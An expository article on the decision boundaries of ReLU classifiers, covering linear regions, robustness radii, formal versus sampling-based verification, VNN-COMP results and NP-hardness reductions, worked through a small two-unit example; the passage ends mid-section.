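# The exact decision boundary of a ReLU network: why it is hard to compute and what sampling can establish about it

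## What is the decision boundary of a ReLU network, and what would it mean to know it exactly?

A ReLU network is a neural network whose hidden units apply the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Many such networks are classifiers, which assign a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, to a class. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. People want to know where the boundary lies in large part because its distance from an input is how far noise or deliberate tampering can move that input before the predicted class can change.

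The decision boundary of a ReLU network consists of finitely many flat pieces, each described exactly by linear equations and inequalities. In principle, anyone with the weights could write the whole boundary down. A large network can have far too many pieces for that, so people usually run it on many inputs and draw statistical conclusions instead. Whether this is good enough depends on what "knowing the boundary" means. The phrase has at least four meanings, which differ even for a network with two hidden units.

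### Why the boundary is flat in pieces

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a layer by a weight matrix, a bias vector and an activation function. The layer multiplies its input by the matrix, adds the bias and applies the activation. A network is a chain of such layers. In a ReLU classifier, the hidden layers use ReLU, and the last layer usually applies no activation and outputs one score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score. With two classes, a single output f(x) is enough. Its sign determines the predicted class, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where f(x) = 0.

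For any particular input, each hidden unit is either on (its weighted sum is positive, and ReLU passes it through) or off (the sum is zero or negative, and the unit outputs zero). The list of which units are on and which are off is the activation pattern. Once the pattern is fixed, nothing nonlinear remains in the network. For one hidden layer with weights W1, W2 and biases b1, b2, the output is

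f(x) = W2 D (W1 x + b1) + b2,

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Multiplying out gives f(x) = w·x + c, with w = W2 D W1 and c = W2 D b1 + b2. This is an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant, and w is its gradient. A deeper network has one such matrix D after each hidden layer, and the product is still affine. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, note that one ordinary evaluation of the network at x supplies all of these matrices, so w and c cost little more than the output itself.

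The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. For a fixed pattern, each hidden unit's on or off state corresponds to a linear inequality in x. Each region of a network with N hidden units is therefore an intersection of N half-spaces, so it is convex.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions of "linear region" in common use, no two of them equivalent. In one of their examples, a network that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)) has eight activation patterns but only three affine formulas. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) states that the inputs with one pattern lie inside a single region defined by the network's function, and that such a region may contain several patterns. Here a linear region always means the set of inputs with one pattern. Some patterns occur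 only on a line or at a point, and *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026), which treats networks without biases, leaves these out. This does not change the boundary, because f is continuous and the full-dimensional regions and their edges cover every input.

Inside one region, the boundary condition f(x) = 0 is the equation w·x + c = 0. If w is not zero, the solutions form a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). Because the region is convex, the hyperplane either misses it or meets it in one connected flat part, called a boundary piece. If w is zero, f is constant on the region, so there is no boundary there unless that constant is zero, in which case the whole region ties. Such ties are rare. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020) classify by comparing the output with a threshold t, and they prove in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* that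 only finitely many values of t can produce ties of this kind, namely the values that the output takes on parts of the input space where it is constant.

With more than two classes, the difference between two scores replaces f, and each region contains at most one piece of the boundary per pair of classes. A point where two scores are equal is on the decision boundary only if those scores are also the highest, since a tie for second place does not change the prediction. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) distinguishes these boundary points from the full set where the two scores are equal.

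### A network with two hidden units

The network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − 1 is small enough to work out by hand. Its two hidden units take x1 and x2 as their inputs, so the regions are the four quadrants of the plane.

| Unit 1, unit 2 | Region | f in the region | Gradient | Boundary piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on, on | x1 > 0, x2 > 0 | x1 + x2 − 1 | (1, 1) | x1 + x2 = 1, between (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
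| on, off | x1 > 0, x2 ≤ 0 | x1 − 1 | (1, 0) | x1 = 1, downwards from (1, 0) |
| off, on | x1 ≤ 0, x2 > 0 | x2 − 1 | (0, 1) | x2 = 1, leftwards from (0, 1) |
| off, off | x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | −1 | (0, 0) | none |

The boundary follows the line x1 = 1 upward to (1, 0), runs diagonally to (0, 1), and then follows the line x2 = 1 to the left. Everything below and to the left of it belongs to the negative class. Each of the two bends lies on a coordinate axis, where one of the hidden units switches on or off.

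In the quadrant where both units are off, f is −1 throughout, so it contains no piece of the boundary. If the last bias were 0 instead of −1, f would be zero on the entire quadrant, and the boundary would have an area. Grigsby and Lindsey use this same quadrant as their example of a degenerate case, though for a unit in the second hidden layer. A slight change in the bias removes the degeneracy, since lowering it from 0 produces an ordinary bent line and raising it leaves no boundary at all.

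Trained networks have boundaries with many more pieces than this, even in two dimensions. In *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023) trained networks to separate two classes in a square, using 300 training points per class. Ordinary training produced a boundary of 491 pieces and a test accuracy of 99.65%. Adversarial training, which trains on inputs altered to mislead the network, produced only about half as many pieces (254) with a nearly equal accuracy of 100%.

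### The distance from a single input

The distance from an input x to the nearest point of the boundary is its robustness radius. A simple estimate of this distance is |f(x)| divided by the length of the gradient at x. Within the region containing x, f is affine, so its output changes by at most the gradient's length per unit of distance, and a straight step along the gradient (or against it) is the quickest way to bring f to zero. The estimate can be wrong because the gradient can change outside that region.

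The shortcut works at (0.25, 0.25), where f is −0.5 and the gradient (1, 1) has length 1.414, so the quotient is 0.354. A step of that length ends at (0.5, 0.5), which lies on the diagonal piece, and the other two pieces are at least 0.79 from the starting point.

Croce and colleagues test whether the shortcut formula can be trusted by comparing its answer with the distance from x to the edge of the linear region containing x. If the formula gives the smaller number, it is exact, because the ball of that radius around x lies inside the region, where the network and the affine function coincide. If the edge is nearer, their theorem guarantees only that no boundary lies closer than the edge. At (0.45, 0.45), the formula gives 0.071 and the edge is 0.45 away, so 0.071 is exact. At (0.25, 0.25), the formula gives 0.354, which is correct, but the edge is 0.25 away, so the test guarantees only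 that the boundary is at least 0.25 away. Proving that the distance is 0.354 requires checking the neighbouring regions.

Elsewhere the formula is simply wrong, and it can err in either direction:

- At (0.1, −0.1) the gradient is (1, 0) and the formula gives 0.9. The diagonal piece, in the next region, is only 0.707 away.
- At (0.1, 3) the formula gives 1.48, but the step ends outside the region, at a point where f is still positive. The nearest boundary point is the corner (0, 1), at a distance of 2.00.
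- At (−0.1, −0.1) the gradient is zero and the formula divides by zero. The boundary is 0.849 away, at (0.5, 0.5).

An overestimate is the dangerous kind of error because it makes an input seem safer than it is. *Just-in-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-Type Networks* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) states the formula for the part of the boundary inside the input's own region, and its only condition on the network is a non-zero gradient. The point (0.1, 3) shows that the foot of the perpendicular must also fall inside the region. The formula fails at (−0.1, −0.1) for a different reason. The score is constant around that point, so the local affine function gives no information about where the boundary is.

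On trained networks, the shortcut gives mixed results. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) compares it with distances computed by searching for the nearest point where the class flips. For distances under 0.01, the shortcut's estimates were too small by a factor of about two. Moving in the gradient's direction until the class changed was much more accurate, giving distances that were on average 1.06 times the true one. For 7% of the data, though, this path left the set of valid images before it reached a boundary. Croce and colleagues found that the regions of normally trained networks were too small for their test to give useful guarantees. When they changed the training to push the region edges away from the data, they could get the exact radius for up to 99% of the test points on some datasets.

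Alexandr and colleagues prove that, even with several classes, if an input has a unique predicted class, the nearest tie between that class and any other is always on the real boundary. If a third class had overtaken both by that point, the predicted class would have tied with it earlier, closer to the input. Finding the distance to the boundary therefore doesn't require checking which ties are for first place, though drawing the boundary does.

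### Four meanings of an exact answer

In the most demanding sense, knowing the boundary exactly means having a full list of its pieces, each with its equation and the inequalities that mark its ends. The list for the running example has three entries. In principle, one can answer every other question about the boundary's position from the list. For example, the distance from any input to the boundary is the smallest of its distances to the listed pieces.

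One could instead ask only for the exact robustness radius of one input. If (0.25, 0.25) has radius 0.354, then no boundary point lies inside the disc of that radius around it, and at least one lies on the disc's edge. This does not determine the two outer pieces of the boundary, but it is often all a user needs, because they are asking about a particular input.

The share of inputs on each side of the boundary is defined only once a probability distribution over inputs is specified. If the inputs are uniform on the square from −2 to 2 in both coordinates, the positive class of the running example covers 7.5 of 16 units of area, or 46.9%. Knowing this exact share reveals little about the boundary's shape, since a classifier that labels an input positive whenever x1 exceeds 0.125 has the same share, but its boundary is one vertical line.

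The last meaning is a reconstruction that is accurate to within a stated distance everywhere. If that distance is 0.1, every true boundary point must have a reconstructed point within 0.1 of it, and every reconstructed point must have a true boundary point within 0.1 of it. Suppose we reconstruct the boundary in the running example by extending the two outer pieces until they meet at (1, 1) and leaving out the diagonal. The corner (1, 1) is 0.707 from the true boundary, and no point on either surface is farther than that from the other surface, so the reconstruction is correct to within 0.71 but not to within 0.5. Unlike the share of inputs, this standard counts errors fully even in places where inputs are rare.

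Closeness of scores is not one of these meanings. Piwek and colleagues point out that f and any positive multiple of f have the same boundary, so one can shrink every score towards zero without moving the boundary. An estimate can also be very close to the true class probabilities everywhere and still fall on the wrong side of one half wherever those probabilities are near one half. They therefore measure a classifier's error by the probability of the set of inputs that it puts on the wrong side.

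### Access to the network, and how hard a problem is

What we can establish also depends on our access to the network. With white-box access, we have the weights and can compute the activation pattern, the gradient and the region around any input. With black-box access, we see only outputs, which may be scores or just labels. For example, the scores f gives at (0.25, 0.25), (0.35, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.35) are −0.5, −0.4 and −0.4, which give the gradient (1, 1) but don't show how far the region extends. With label-only access, all three queries return "negative", which doesn't reveal the gradient.

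Labels still carry some information about the inside of the network. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) builds on an observation by Carlini and colleagues that the boundary bends exactly where it crosses the surface on which a single unit switches. In the running example, the bends are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and someone with only labels could find them. All four regions meet at the origin, but every point near the origin has the same label, so someone querying labels there could not tell that the regions meet.

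Even with full access to the network, the computation can be difficult, and theorists describe that difficulty by sorting problems into classes. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the length of the input. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a proof that can be checked that fast. "Does any input in this box receive the wrong class?" is in NP because a single misclassified input proves a "yes". coNP contains the questions for which a "no" has a quickly checkable proof. One example is whether a ReLU network outputs zero everywhere, since a single input with a non-zero output proves a "no". *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that this question is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in coNP.

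A problem in NP is to decide whether a solution exists, and the corresponding problem in the class #P (read "sharp P") is to count the solutions. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) turns any logical formula of a standard form in n variables into a ReLU network and a set of 2^n inputs, one for each assignment of true or false to the variables. Among these inputs, the network outputs zero on exactly those whose assignments satisfy the formula. Counting those zeros is therefore as hard as counting the formula's solutions, which is at least as hard as deciding whether a solution exists, because anyone who has the count knows whether it is zero.

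## How does finding the boundary differ from verifying a property?

Most software for analysing ReLU networks performs formal verification rather than describing the decision boundary. Formal verification determines whether a stated property holds for every input in a stated region. Its result is short, while a list of boundary pieces can be enormous.

### The verification question

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a verification problem as a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs. The input condition defines a region, for example all images in which no pixel differs from a given photograph by more than ε. The output condition might be that the photograph's class scores higher than every other class. The network has the property if the output condition holds for every input in the region. In this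 example, the property is local robustness.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that, in practice, verifiers look for a counterexample to the property, meaning an input in the region that breaks the output condition. Finding one refutes the property, and showing that none exists proves it.

Verifying that the predicted class stays the same across a region is a question about the boundary. Suppose the region is connected and f is negative somewhere in it. Since f is continuous, it cannot become positive without passing through zero, so f is negative on the whole region exactly when the region contains no boundary point. Verification therefore either proves that the region contains no boundary point or produces a single input where f is not negative.

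In the running example, the property f < 0 holds on the square where both coordinates run from −0.5 to 0.4, because the largest value of f there is 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.2. If we extend the square so that both coordinates run up to 0.6, the property fails, because f = 0.2 at (0.6, 0.6). That one point is enough to disprove the property, but finding the boundary also requires working out that it crosses the larger square in a straight line from (0.4, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.4).

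### Bounding the output over a whole region

A verifier cannot evaluate a network on infinitely many inputs, so it computes an upper bound on f over the region. If the bound is negative, the property holds.

Interval bound propagation gets such a bound with the least computation. It computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit, layer by layer. To find the upper limit of a weighted sum, it uses the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero. On the smaller square, each hidden unit receives a number between −0.5 and 0.4 and outputs one between 0 and 0.4, so f lies between −1 and −0.2. This single pass proves the property on parts of all four quadrants without listing the quadrants.

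Interval arithmetic loses information because it doesn't track that different units depend on the same inputs. In a small example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, y1 = x1 + x2, and y2 = x1 − x2. The sum y1 + y2 equals 2·x1, so it lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic uses only the ranges of y1 and y2, which are each −2 to 2, so it puts the sum between −4 and 4. Such errors multiply in a deep network.

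Linear bound propagation keeps track of these dependencies. It first uses the limits l and u on a unit's weighted sum z to check whether the unit can switch within the region. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the unit is stable, and ReLU acts on it as a linear function. If l < 0 < u, the unit is unstable, and the method encloses ReLU between two straight lines:

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with λ between 0 and 1.

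The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph over the interval. The method works backwards from the output, substituting these lines into each layer until it has a linear function of the original inputs that lies above f everywhere in the region. The maximum of a linear function over a box is easy to find. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe two versions of the method, CROWN, which fixes the slope λ of each lower line, and α-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes to tighten the result.

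Both kinds of bound propagation are sound because the upper bound is never below the true maximum, so they never verify a false property. They are also incomplete because the upper bound can be positive even when f is negative throughout, in which case the method returns "unknown".

### Branch and bound

A complete verifier always reaches a definite answer if it has enough time. It usually does this by branch and bound, which splits a problem whenever the bound is too loose and tries again on the parts.

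For example, suppose the input can change from the origin by a total of 0.9, divided in any way between the two coordinates. The region is the diamond |x1| + |x2| ≤ 0.9, and f is negative on all of it, with a maximum of −0.1. Each coordinate can range from −0.9 to 0.9, so intervals give an upper bound of 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. Linear bounds are tighter. The upper line for each unit is 0.5(z + 0.9), so f ≤ 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 0.1, which is at most 0.35 on the diamond. Neither upper bound is negative, so neither method can prove that f is negative on the diamond.

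Branch and bound picks an unstable unit and splits the inputs into those that turn it on and those that turn it off. The unit's ReLU is linear in each part, so the method no longer needs to approximate it.

| Part of the diamond | Linear function above f | Its maximum | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 0.1 | 0.35 | split on unit 1 |
| Unit 1 off | 0.5·x2 − 0.55 | −0.1 | none, proved |
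| Unit 1 on | x1 + 0.5·x2 − 0.55 | 0.35 | split on unit 2 |
| Unit 1 on, unit 2 off | x1 − 1 | −0.1 | none, proved |
| Both on | x1 + x2 − 1 | −0.1 | none, proved |

The verifier needed only three successful bounds, although the diamond overlaps all four linear regions, because the bound for "unit 1 off" covered two regions at once. In a larger network, a bound that succeeds while 30 units are still unstable can rule out a counterexample in up to 2^30 activation patterns, about a billion, in one calculation.

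In the worst case, the verifier has to split on every unstable unit. The network is then affine on each part, so the bound is exact and the search ends. But each split can double the number of parts, and because the problem is NP-complete, no known method avoids exponential growth in every case.

Typical cases need much less search. Ren and colleagues recorded the search trees of α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, on five networks that classify handwritten digits or small photographs. The trees had 163 to 2,535 nodes, whereas a full tree over 20 unstable units has more than a million leaves. In at least 96.6% of the steps from a problem to one of its parts, the bound did not get worse. They used this regularity to fix several units at a time and skip the levels in between, which cut the average verification time by 17% to 30%.

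Someone who wants the whole boundary cannot save work in the same way. The parts of the region that a verifier discards contain no boundary, so ruling them out doesn't describe any of it. Where the boundary does enter the region, the verifier can stop at the first counterexample, but a full description must include every piece of the boundary in the region.

### What repeated verification can reveal

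We can find an input's robustness radius as precisely as we like by verifying discs of different sizes around it. For example, the true radius at (0.25, 0.25) is 0.354, but suppose we know only that it is between 0 and 1. The property f < 0 fails on the disc of radius 0.5, holds at radius 0.25, fails at 0.375, holds at 0.3125 and 0.34375, and fails at 0.359. These six queries show that the radius is between 0.344 and 0.359. Each further query halves this range, and 20 queries in total narrow it to a width of about a millionth.

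This procedure is bisection, and it needs a definite answer at each step. If an incomplete verifier returns "unknown", the largest disc it has verified still gives a lower bound on the radius, and the nearest counterexample gives an upper bound. The radius also depends on how distance is measured. Many benchmark problems let every coordinate move by up to ε, which makes the region a box instead of a disc. By that measure, the boundary is 0.25 away from (0.25, 0.25), because moving both coordinates by 0.25 reaches (0.5, 0.5).

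We learn nothing about the shape of the boundary elsewhere by verifying discs around this input, however many we check. A second classifier, g(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 − 1, has no ReLU units, and its boundary is one straight line. Its robustness radius at (0.25, 0.25) is also 0.354, so verification gives the same result for f and g on every disc centered there. Yet at (2, −2), f is 1 and g is −1, so the two classifiers assign that point to different classes.

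To learn the boundary's shape, we would have to verify regions all over the input space. We could cut the square from −2 to 2 into boxes of side 0.1 and check whether f is negative throughout or positive throughout each box. A box that fails both checks must contain a boundary point, and every boundary point lies in such a box. These checks cover 1,600 boxes and locate the boundary to within 0.14, the diagonal of a box. With five inputs, the same grid has 40^5 boxes, or 102.4 million. Subdividing only the boxes that might contain boundary would avoid most of these, but a single flat piece of boundary stretching across the five-dimensional cube can still pass through 40^4 of them, or 2.56 million.

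### "Verification" by sampling

Some methods called verification run the network on random inputs and typically conclude, with 99% confidence, that at most a fraction p of inputs break the property. Formal verification proves that the property holds for every input. The statistical claim allows exceptions, and the fraction p depends on the distribution from which the inputs are drawn. The claim can also be false if the sample is unlucky, which is why it comes with a confidence level.

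*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop organised by Rajeev Alur, describes the trade-off between testing, formal verification and statistical verification. Formal verification gives a formal guarantee, which testing does not, but it has serious trouble with large systems and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because these usually have no mathematical formula. Statistical verification suits uncertain systems more naturally, but its guarantees are only probabilistic.

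In the running example, the correct answer to the formal question is "no" on each of three squares, but random sampling can miss the violations. On the square from −0.5 to 0.6, the inputs that break f < 0 form a small triangle with 1.65% of the area, and 100 inputs drawn uniformly from the square have a 19% chance of all missing it. On the square from −0.5 to 0.51, the triangle shrinks to 0.02% of the area, and the chance that all 100 inputs miss it rises to 98%. On the square from −0.5 to 0.5, only the corner (0.5, 0.5) breaks the property, because f is exactly zero there. The violation probability is then zero, so random sampling will never find the corner.

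The next table sets the tasks side by side for the running example.

| Task | Answer | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Verify f < 0 on the square from −0.5 to 0.6 | No, with (0.6, 0.6) as witness | Certain: the boundary enters the square |
| Bisect for the radius at (0.25, 0.25) | Between 0.344 and 0.359 after six queries | Certain, but only for this input |
| Sample the square from −0.5 to 0.6 | An estimate of the violating share, which is really 1.65% | Holds with a stated confidence, for uniform inputs on this square |
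| Describe the boundary | Three pieces, with their equations and ends | Certain, and covers every input |

### What current verifiers solve

Since 2020, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year on shared problems. The organisers standardised the hardware in 2021, and in 2025 and 2026 all tools ran on machines of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and running out of time scores zero. Many problems concern local robustness, but others don't involve a class boundary, such as a set on whether a network's predictions for a power grid keep voltages within their limits.

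α,β-CROWN won the 2025 competition, solving 2,575 of the 2,699 instances in the main track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). It combines linear bounds with branch and bound, and it runs on graphics processors so that it can bound thousands of parts at once. It won again in 2026, solving 3,164 of 3,373 instances, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Vibecheck, which two developers built over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

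These totals hide large differences between the problem sets. The following results are for α,β-CROWN in 2026.

| Problem set | Network | Time per instance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 300 hidden units, 5 inputs | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 128 hidden units, 30 inputs | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG16 (photographs) | 138 million parameters, 150,528 inputs | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
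| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 3.6 million parameters | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Challenging Certified Training | networks trained to be easier to verify | 6 minutes on average | 38 of 60 |

The largest network in the table was not the hardest to verify. Some of the VGG16 properties allow only one pixel to change, and a small input region leaves few units unstable even in a large network. Difficulty also depends on how the instances were selected. The CIFAR-100 set excludes every image that plain CROWN is enough to verify, so the remaining images need either stronger bounds or a counterexample.

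The results of SuperSimple, another entry in the 2026 competition, give an idea of how much branching contributes. This deliberately basic tool searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds, without branching. It solved 1,551 instances, a little under half. On the CIFAR-100 set, it found 33 counterexamples, as many as α,β-CROWN, but proved no properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127.

The last row of the table comes from a larger experiment on verification timeouts. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the problem set, took six image classifiers trained for provable robustness and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out. For one network, the verifier proved local robustness for 60.28% of the images and timed out on 14.33%, so the true share of robust images could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%. Kaulen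 then chose the 60 competition instances to include many slow ones, 18 of which had timed out in the larger experiment.

### When a verdict of "safe" is wrong

An algorithm's soundness assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the results twice, once accepting only counterexamples that still worked when replayed and once allowing an error of one millionth. The 2026 rules use a fixed reference program to replay each counterexample. A counterexample that misses the output condition by at most 0.0001 still earns points, but it cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that inputs extremely close to a boundary may still change class depending on how the computation is carried out. The exact boundary may therefore differ slightly from the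 boundary of the network as software runs it.

Sampling can go wrong on a much larger scale. SobolBox, a black-box tool, evaluates the network on evenly spread inputs, searches near the highest and lowest outputs it finds, and returns "safe" if it finds no violation. The true extremes may lie beyond the ones it found, and its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". On the 1,080 safeNLP instances in 2025, SobolBox found 215 counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 647. With the small tolerance, the organisers accepted 413 of SobolBox's "safe" verdicts and penalised 403 of its answers. Under the strict rule they penalised only 21, so most of the 403 penalties depended on counterexamples that narrowly failed on replay.

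NNV, another competitor, includes a method based on conformal prediction, which gives only probabilistic guarantees. In 2025 it returned "safe" for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances. It probably used this method, since α,β-CROWN could prove only 100. Kaulen and colleagues ranked NNV first on that problem set under the strict rule. Once they allowed the small tolerance, 19 of the 190 verdicts counted as wrong and NNV dropped to last.

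## Why is the exact boundary hard to compute even when every weight is known?

If the weights of a ReLU network are known, one evaluation is enough to work out its exact behaviour around a single input. Computing the whole boundary is hard because a network with N hidden units can have up to 2^N activation patterns, and the boundary may pass through the regions corresponding to almost all of them.

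Computing the exact boundary can be hard in three ways, even when every weight is known. It can be hard to tell whether a box of inputs contains any of the boundary. The boundary can have too many pieces to write down, even when the pieces are easy to find. Counting the pieces can also be hard, even without listing them. These are worst-case results, so they imply that no fast method works for every network, but not that most networks are hard. How much they matter in practice depends on whether a realistic restriction, such as few inputs or slightly noisy weights, eliminates the hard cases.

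### Finding out whether a box contains any boundary

The usual way to prove a problem hard is to encode a known hard problem in it, in this case satisfiability. A formula here is a list of m clauses, each made of three literals, where a literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. A clause holds if at least one of its literals is true, and the formula is satisfiable if some assignment of the variables makes every clause hold. With n variables there are 2^n assignments, and nobody knows a method that avoids exponential time on every formula.

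*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) turns such a formula into a network with one hidden layer and four ReLUs per clause. Each variable becomes an input x_i between 0 (false) and 1 (true), so a literal has the value x_i, or 1 − x_i if it is a negation. Each clause has three literal units, one per literal, which compute ReLU(v − 1/2), where v is the literal's value. Its fourth unit, the overflow unit, computes ReLU(a − 1/3), where a is the average of the three literal values. The output g adds 2/3 of every literal unit and subtracts every overflow unit.

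For the single clause "x1 or x2 or x3", four inputs show how this works.

| Input | Literal units | Average a | Overflow unit | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1/2, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 0, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 | −1/6 |

At a corner of the cube, a satisfied clause contributes 1/3, no matter how many of its literals are true, and a failed clause contributes 0. Without the overflow unit, (1, 1, 1) would score 1, and three true literals in one clause could make up for a failure in another.

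The inputs between the corners matter too, because the question covers the whole cube. If some fractional input scored higher than every corner, the maximum would tell us nothing about true and false. Soltanalian proves that this cannot happen, and the argument works clause by clause. Let D be the sum, over the clause's three literals, of the distance from the variable to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. A little algebra turns the clause's contribution into

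min(a, 1/3) − D/3.

Suppose we round every input to the nearer of 0 and 1. If a clause holds after rounding, it contributes 1/3, the most this expression can reach. If it fails after rounding, each literal's value before rounding was its variable's distance from the nearer end, so a was D/3 and the contribution was min(a, 1/3) − a, which is at most zero. After rounding, the contribution is zero. Rounding therefore never lowers the output, so the maximum over the cube is at a corner. This maximum equals (m − u*)/3, where u* is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied.

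We can turn this into a question about a boundary by defining f as the output minus (m/3 − 1/6). If the formula is satisfiable, u* is 0 and f reaches its maximum of 1/6 at a satisfying corner. At the centre of the cube, every clause contributes −1/6, so f is 1/6 − m/2, which is negative. The boundary must therefore cross the line between the centre and that corner. If the formula is not satisfiable, u* is at least 1, f never rises above −1/6, and the cube contains no boundary. A boundary therefore exists in the cube exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so a fast method for detecting boundaries would also decide satisfiability quickly, which makes detection NP-hard.

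The difference between the two cases can be small. There are eight ways to choose which of three variables to negate in a clause, and every assignment violates exactly one of the eight resulting clauses. The network built from these clauses has 32 ReLUs, and the maximum of f is −1/6, so it has no boundary. Soltanalian also uses a variant that replaces "x1 or x2 or x3" with a second copy of a clause that holds when all three variables are false. Now (0, 0, 0) satisfies every clause, f reaches 1/6 there, and a boundary appears. By the formula above, f can be positive only where x1 + x2 + x3 is below 1/16, a corner that takes up less than one part in 24,000 of the cube.

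Restricting the input to a small region does not make verification easy in general, although it can leave few units unstable even in a large network. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) shows this with a network built from a graph whose edges carry positive and negative weights w_ij. The network outputs the sum of w_ij |x_i − x_j| over the edges, using two ReLUs for each absolute value. When the inputs are zeros and ones, the output is the total weight of the edges between nodes set to zero and nodes set to one. Deciding whether any split of the nodes makes this total positive is NP-complete. The network has no biases, so halving an input halves the output, and if a positive output exists anywhere, one exists arbitrarily close to the origin. Every unit switches on a surface through the origin, so all of them remain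 unstable in any ball around it, however small. The paper then moves the origin to another point to prove that verification is hard for every input region that contains a ball, even with one hidden layer and a single output.

### A boundary too long to write down

Even if boundary points were easy to find, writing them all down could still be impossible. This can happen in a network with only one input.

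The tent map t(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 1/2) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. It equals 1/2 at x = 1/4 and 3/4. Applying t again gives t(t(x)), which rises and falls twice over the same interval and equals 1/2 at x = 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. Each further application doubles the number of points where the output equals 1/2, because t(x) covers the whole interval from 0 to 1 once as x crosses each half of it.

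Composing L copies takes L hidden layers of two units each. If we subtract 1/2 from the final output, the decision boundary consists of the 2^L odd multiples of 1/2^(L+1) between 0 and 1. For L = 20, the network has 40 units and 1,048,576 boundary points, about a millionth apart. With 200 units, it has about 1.3 × 10^30 boundary points, and listing them at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

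Depth is essential here because a single hidden layer of N units can divide a line into at most N + 1 intervals, with at most one crossing in each. With more inputs, one layer is enough. The running example extends to d inputs and d hidden units as ReLU(x1) + … + ReLU(xd) − 1. The boundary has one piece for each non-empty set of active units, on which the corresponding inputs sum to 1 and the others are zero or negative. That makes 2^d − 1 pieces, or three for d = 2 and 1,048,575 for d = 20.

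Both of these boundaries have short descriptions (one is "all odd multiples of 1/2^21") because their weights were chosen in a way that makes them regular. The boundary of Soltanalian's network surrounds the corners of the cube that satisfy an arbitrary formula, so a short description of those corners would also be a short description of all the formula's solutions. In general, the only short description available is the network itself.

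The length of the list and the difficulty of the search are independent. The tent network has an enormous boundary, but one can tell immediately whether a given interval contains part of it. For an unsatisfiable formula, Soltanalian's network has no boundary in the cube, so the correct list is empty, but establishing that is hard. The hardness of the search assumes that P and NP are different, which almost all theorists believe but nobody has proved. The time needed to print the list doesn't depend on that assumption, because a million lines would take a million steps to print even if satisfiability turned out to be easy.

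### Counting the pieces

Writing down the number of pieces takes much less space than listing them, since 1,048,576 has only seven digits. We can compute this number for the tent network without visiting the crossings, but no known method does this for networks in general.

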